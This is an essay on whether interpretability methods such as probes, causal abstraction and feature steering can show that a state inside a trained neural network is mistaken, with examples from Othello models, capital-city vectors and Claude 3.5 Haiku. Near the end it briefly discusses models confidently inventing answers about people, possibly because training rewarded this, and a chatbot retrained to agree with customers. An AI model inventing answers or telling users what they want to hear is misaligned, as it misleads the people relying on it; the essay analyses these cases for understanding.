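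They also suggest that the contents of a network's states may not match human concepts, since its training and its standards of success are so unlike ours. The vacuum's network may have no state that means "edge" or "little light is coming back". It was trained to avoid falls and needless stops, so a state might mean something closer to "going on here will be worse than stopping". That state would be false on the black carpet, where going on would do no harm, but true at any drop the vacuum would fall down, even one too shallow to look like a cliff to a person.

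## How could one tell that a state inside a trained network is mistaken?

An engineer studying what the states of the vacuum's network mean has an advantage over anyone who studies frogs, because she can record every number inside the network, change any of them and send the vacuum up to the same carpet again. Researchers call the numbers a network computes for a given input its activations. Interpretability is the attempt to explain a network's behaviour from its inner workings.

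The usual first step is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from the network's activations. Suppose the engineer trains one to tell edges from pale floors, then tests it on 100 edges, 90 pale floors and 10 black carpets. The vacuum's sensor can't distinguish a black carpet from a drop, so the probe classifies all ten carpets as edges and is right 190 times out of 200. A second probe, for "little light is coming back", is right all 200 times. We can't tell from these scores whether the network has a state that means "edge" and was wrong ten times, or one that means "little light is coming back" and was never wrong. If anything, the scores support the second interpretation, as correlation did with the horse detector.

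People who search for states by correlation alone may overlook a network's mistakes. If a network sometimes mistakes a cow for a horse, its horse state will also occur when only a cow is there. A researcher looking for a state that occurs exactly when a horse is there will pass over this one or call it polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several different things.

In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) apply the disjunction problem to the claim that large models of different kinds are converging on one picture of reality. The evidence for this claim is that inputs that produce similar activations in one model tend to do so in another. Landau and Keren argue that such comparisons can't show what a state represents or distinguish an accurate state from a mistaken one. They also cite Gröger and colleagues (2026), who proved that chance correlations multiply as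 models grow and found that much of the apparent convergence disappeared when they corrected for this.

### Carrying information, using it and getting it wrong

A probe's success is hard to interpret, even apart from the question of mistakes. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a survey of the method, notes that researchers have taken success to show that the network contains good-quality information, that the information is readable, or that it is easy to extract. None of these implies that the network uses the information.

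In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding proposes three conditions, each with a test, for saying that a network's activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the network must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property.

Researchers test whether activations carry information about a property by training a probe to predict the property from them, then checking whether it succeeds on new inputs. As with the horse detector, the information is the amount by which the activations reduce uncertainty about the property. A probe's average error, in bits, can't be lower than the uncertainty that remains. So if nouns and verbs are equally common, the uncertainty starts at 1 bit, and a probe with an average error of 0.2 bits shows that the activations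 carry at least 0.8 bits about whether a word is a noun or a verb. A powerful probe might memorise the answers, so researchers also train probes on random labels and distrust any design that can learn those too.

To test whether a network uses a piece of information, we remove it and see how the output changes. Suppose a model has to continue "the man with the children", and gives "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent. If it relies on a state that encodes whether the subject is singular, erasing that information should leave the two words at about 50 per cent each. If the model switches to "was" instead, the edit has disturbed something else. Harding therefore requires an edit that makes every plausible probe for the property less certain and leaves probes for other properties roughly unchanged. She uses probes as stand-ins for the rest of the network because nobody knows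 exactly how it uses the activations.

A researcher can test whether a state misrepresents something by correcting it and checking whether the network's output improves. Suppose BERT, a language model from 2018, classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it has represented "waltzes" as a verb. She changes the activations until the probes classify the word as a noun, leaving other properties unchanged. If BERT then assigns a higher probability that the sentence is grammatical, its original state misrepresented the word. Copying in activations from another sentence with a noun in that position would be easier, but it assumes that the network represented the other sentence correctly.

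Harding's test makes "this state is mistaken" a claim that an experiment can refute, which a probe can't do. But the result depends on the task. If the engineer changes the network's state from "edge" to "no edge", the vacuum on the black carpet drives on and cleans it. Its owner wanted this, so by Harding's test the state was mistaken. In the neighbour's house, the same edit sends the vacuum into the nursery, so the test finds no mistake. Harding defines a task as a set of inputs with a measure of how good each output is. She deliberately stipulates the task to avoid having to settle whether a network has tasks of its own.

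Someone also has to choose which property to test for. If the property is "little light is coming back", the state on the carpet is already correct and needs no edit. Harding allows that if no edit can change what a state registers about one property without changing what it registers about another, it may be indeterminate which of the two the state represents. The vacuum's network is probably such a case. It detects edges only from the returning light, so any edit that makes it register "no edge" will also make it register "plenty of light".

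### A simple algorithm with exceptions

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) approach the third condition through the algorithm a network carries out. Their example is a puzzle that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. It shows two pairs of objects, and the answer is "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. A simple algorithm compares the objects in each pair, then checks whether the two results agree.

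On their account, a network implements this algorithm if we can match the algorithm's steps to parts of the network so that changing a part has the same effect as changing the matching step. Geiger and colleagues tested this in 2024 on a network that had learned the puzzle. No group of individual neurons corresponded to the intermediate steps, but they found the steps when they described a layer's activations along rotated axes, each of which mixed many neurons. A state that matches the second comparison can then mean "these two are the same".

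Now suppose that the network gets one pair in a thousand wrong. When it sees a star and a pentagon, it goes into the state it is normally in for a matching pair, and gives the wrong answer. Whether that state is mistaken depends on which algorithm the network is carrying out. It is natural to assume that the network checks whether two objects are the same, in which case it has misrepresented this pair. But an algorithm that checks whether they are "the same, or a star and a pentagon" fits the network perfectly, while the simple algorithm fits it only 999 times in 1,000. If the network is carrying out the more complicated algorithm, its state was accurate.

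This is the choice between plus and quus again, except that we can now inspect the mechanism. Geiger and colleagues conclude that misrepresentation seems possible only if we may sometimes prefer an algorithm over one that fits better. They suggest two reasons for this. The simpler algorithm may predict more in new cases, and the larger system may treat the wrong answer as an error and tend to correct it.

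The first reason can be tested. If the network confuses a star with a pentagon because it is insensitive to small differences in outline, it should confuse other similar shapes too. The list of exceptions will then keep growing, while the description "it compares shapes but misses small differences" will predict the new mistakes. The description's success at prediction is a fact about the network, not only about what is convenient for us. The second reason applies while training continues, but a finished network that is no longer updated may never be corrected.

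### Changing the board

In 2023 Li and colleagues described a network trained to predict moves in the board game Othello from records of games. Although the network was never shown a board, a probe could read the positions of the discs from its activations. When the researchers altered this internal board, the network's predicted moves changed accordingly. The network was therefore using the information, and the probe hadn't merely found a correlation.

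The experiment also comes close to deliberately making a network mistaken. After the edit, the internal board no longer matches the position the moves have produced, and a move that is legal on one may be illegal on the other. The rules of Othello and the moves so far determine which board is right, whatever the network does, but most of what people write about has no such rules to settle what is correct.

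*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, by Iwan Williams, describes a less clear-cut case, in which Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) studied how language models answer questions about capital cities. When a model that had just seen "France" and "Paris" had to give the capital of Poland, certain layers added a particular vector to the activations. The model answered "Warsaw" with this addition and "Poland" without it. When the researchers added the same vector while the model was processing other countries, "China" became "Beijing" and "Somalia" became "Mogadishu". Often, however, the edit only moved the right capital up the model's ranking of possible answers, and in 37 per cent of cases it had no effect.

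The relation between each country's vector and its capital's seems to mirror a relation between the places. Williams calls this kind of mirroring a structural correspondence, and argues that it gives states content only if the system exploits it in a way that explains the system's success. He sets two requirements for this. First, later processing has to respond to the relation among the internal states. Brain cells might differ slightly in colour in a pattern that mirrors something outside, but nothing in the brain responds to their colour. Second, the system's success has to depend on how well the relation matches what it supposedly represents. Distances in a frog's neural activity might happen to match distances between asteroids, but that wouldn't help explain how the frog catches flies.

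The experiment on capitals bears on the first requirement. For the second, Williams turns to Chen and colleagues (2023), who trained probes to read a city's latitude and longitude from the activations of two models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. They then pushed the activations towards or away from the values the probe associated with the city's true location, and asked the models to name the city's country. Pushing away from the true location made the answers much worse. Pushing towards it improved them by much less, though still by a statistically significant amount. The researchers suspected this was because the models were already close to the best they could do.

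Making answers worse by spoiling a state shows that the network uses it. Only the push towards the truth resembles Harding's correction, so only that result suggests that the models got countries wrong because they misrepresented the locations. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the models use these states than that the states were mistaken.

Williams thinks it isn't yet good evidence about real places either. Both models had learned only to predict missing or following words, so he would measure their success by how probable their answers are as text, not by whether those answers are true. He imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still outputs "Warsaw" would then give a false answer but correctly predict what people will write. If people's judgements of accuracy have also shaped the model, Williams thinks its task includes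 getting the facts right, and that "Warsaw" is a failure.

He proposes an experiment to distinguish the geography of capitals from the statistics of words. The two may differ, since people may mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra. Researchers could adjust a layer to fit one more closely, then the other, and see which adjustment makes the model more successful. For a model that only predicts text, the better adjustment is the one that yields more probable words, but the model might still use real geography to produce them.

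Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, objects to making success a condition of representation. A traveller who always holds his map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, but he still has a map of Toronto. Yetman requires only that a state carry information, that the system be able to exploit it in a way that enables robust behaviour, whether good or bad, and that the state help cause that behaviour.

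The traveller's case also shows how hard it can be to locate a mistake. Reversing everything on the map would get him home, so an experimenter who looked only at results might conclude that the map was wrong. Harding can reply that her test concerns the state as the rest of the system reads it, and that the map, as the traveller reads it, puts Lake Ontario north of the city. But most of us would say that the map is accurate and he is misreading it. We would be surer if a companion used the same map and arrived safely.

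### A familiar name

A chatbot asked about someone it has no information on may decline to answer or make something up. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studies the inner workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, using features, which are patterns of activation that researchers isolate and label. By default, part of the network leads the model to decline. Features for "known entities" suppress this, so the model answers a question about Michael Jordan.

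A review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy as an example of how this can go wrong. His name may be familiar enough to activate the features even if the model lacks the requested information. Nothing then stops the model from answering, so it makes something up. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) found similar features in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and tested their effects by intervening on them in *Do I Know This Entity?*.

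Whether the feature misfired for Karpathy depends on what it means. If it means "this name is familiar", it was accurate, because his name is familiar. It was false only if it means something like "the model knows enough to answer".

The label "known entity" doesn't settle whether the state is mistaken, since the researchers could have written "familiar name" instead. Their wish to prevent made-up answers doesn't settle it either, since a company that used the model to write spoof biographies might be delighted with the same response.

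Training is a better candidate, although its stages may support different answers. For a model that is learning to predict text, a plausible title after "Karpathy's paper" may be a good guess even if no such paper exists. Preference tuning gives more reason to say that the feature "misfires". Perhaps the feature came to suppress refusals because this let the model give true answers about people like Michael Jordan. If so, it failed to do the same for Karpathy. But if the judges also approved of confidently invented answers, the feature may be doing what training rewarded.

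The part of the network that uses the feature stops the model from declining, which helps a user only if the model can recall the answer. On a consumer-based account like Millikan's, that is a reason to read the feature as "the model knows enough to answer". We could also apply Harding's test by turning the feature down when the model is asked about Karpathy. If the model then declined, the feature would count as mistaken, provided that declining is better than inventing an answer. I think most users would agree that it is, but that standard comes from them or from training, not from how the network is connected.

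*Entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, a post on how such features work across languages, reports that Gemma confidently places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when the prompt is in Arabic. The model has presumably recognised the tower, so a feature that means "familiar" is accurate, and the false state is whichever one supplied the city.

### Bad predictions and later corrections

We can avoid arguing about functions by saying that a state is mistaken when it leads to a bad prediction. Suppose a network receives an image of an animal at dusk and predicts what a camera will show when someone switches on a light. If it assigns nearly all its probability to a horse's plain brown coat and the light reveals a spotted cow, the prediction was wrong, whatever we call the state behind it. If it had split its probability between the two coats, we could call that state "horse or cow at dusk"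 and find no mistake. This proposal doesn't depend on a history of selection, and it works for things that don't affect anyone's survival, such as whether a light in the sky is a star or a comet.

The proposal handles single cases badly. The horse detector fired for 95 horses and 5 cows, so a network that predicted a horse with 95 per cent confidence each time would have had the odds exactly right. No single cow would show that it had predicted badly, yet we want to say it was wrong about all five. The proposal also assumes that we know what the network is predicting. A language model that continues an essay by someone who believes the earth is flat may predict the next sentence perfectly by writing something false.

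Another proposal is that a response is a mistake if later learning removes it. Suppose no cow had ever passed at dusk before, so nothing in the past could have selected against firing at one. The observer tells a friend that she saw a horse, the friend points out the horns, and she never makes the same response again. Her response was then a mistake. If it had persisted, her state would have meant "horse or cow at dusk" all along. The detector with the morning inspections would also have been wrong about cows on this view.

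But a mistake would then depend on the future, which is strange. Two copies of a network might respond to the same cow in the same way just before their owner deletes one and retrains the other to respond differently. Only the retrained copy's earlier response would count as a mistake. We could say instead that a response is mistaken if further training *would* remove it, but then the kind of training matters. A company that retrained a chatbot to agree with its customers would remove many true answers. The removal of a response is evidence of a mistake only if the training favours accuracy, and we still have to say what it means for this state to be accurate.

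The idea of a mistaken state is useful for repairing a network, though it may not be needed for predicting what the network will do. Some people who work on interpretability doubt that they need it, because they want to know what each part does so that they can predict the whole. If a part responds to horses and a few cows, they can label it "horses and a few cows" instead of calling the cows errors. But someone repairing the network needs to know which part is at fault. If the feature that responded to Karpathy's name means "the model knows enough to answer", it needs to become more sensitive to what the model can recall. If it only means "this name is familiar", it is working well, and the fault lies in the part that produces an answer because the name is familiar.

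An experiment could help choose between these repairs. Suppose another part of the network uses the same feature to decide whether to explain who somebody is. That decision should depend on familiarity, so Karpathy's name should activate the feature. Changing the feature so that it stayed off would prevent the invention, but the model might then start introducing Karpathy to people who had asked about him by name.
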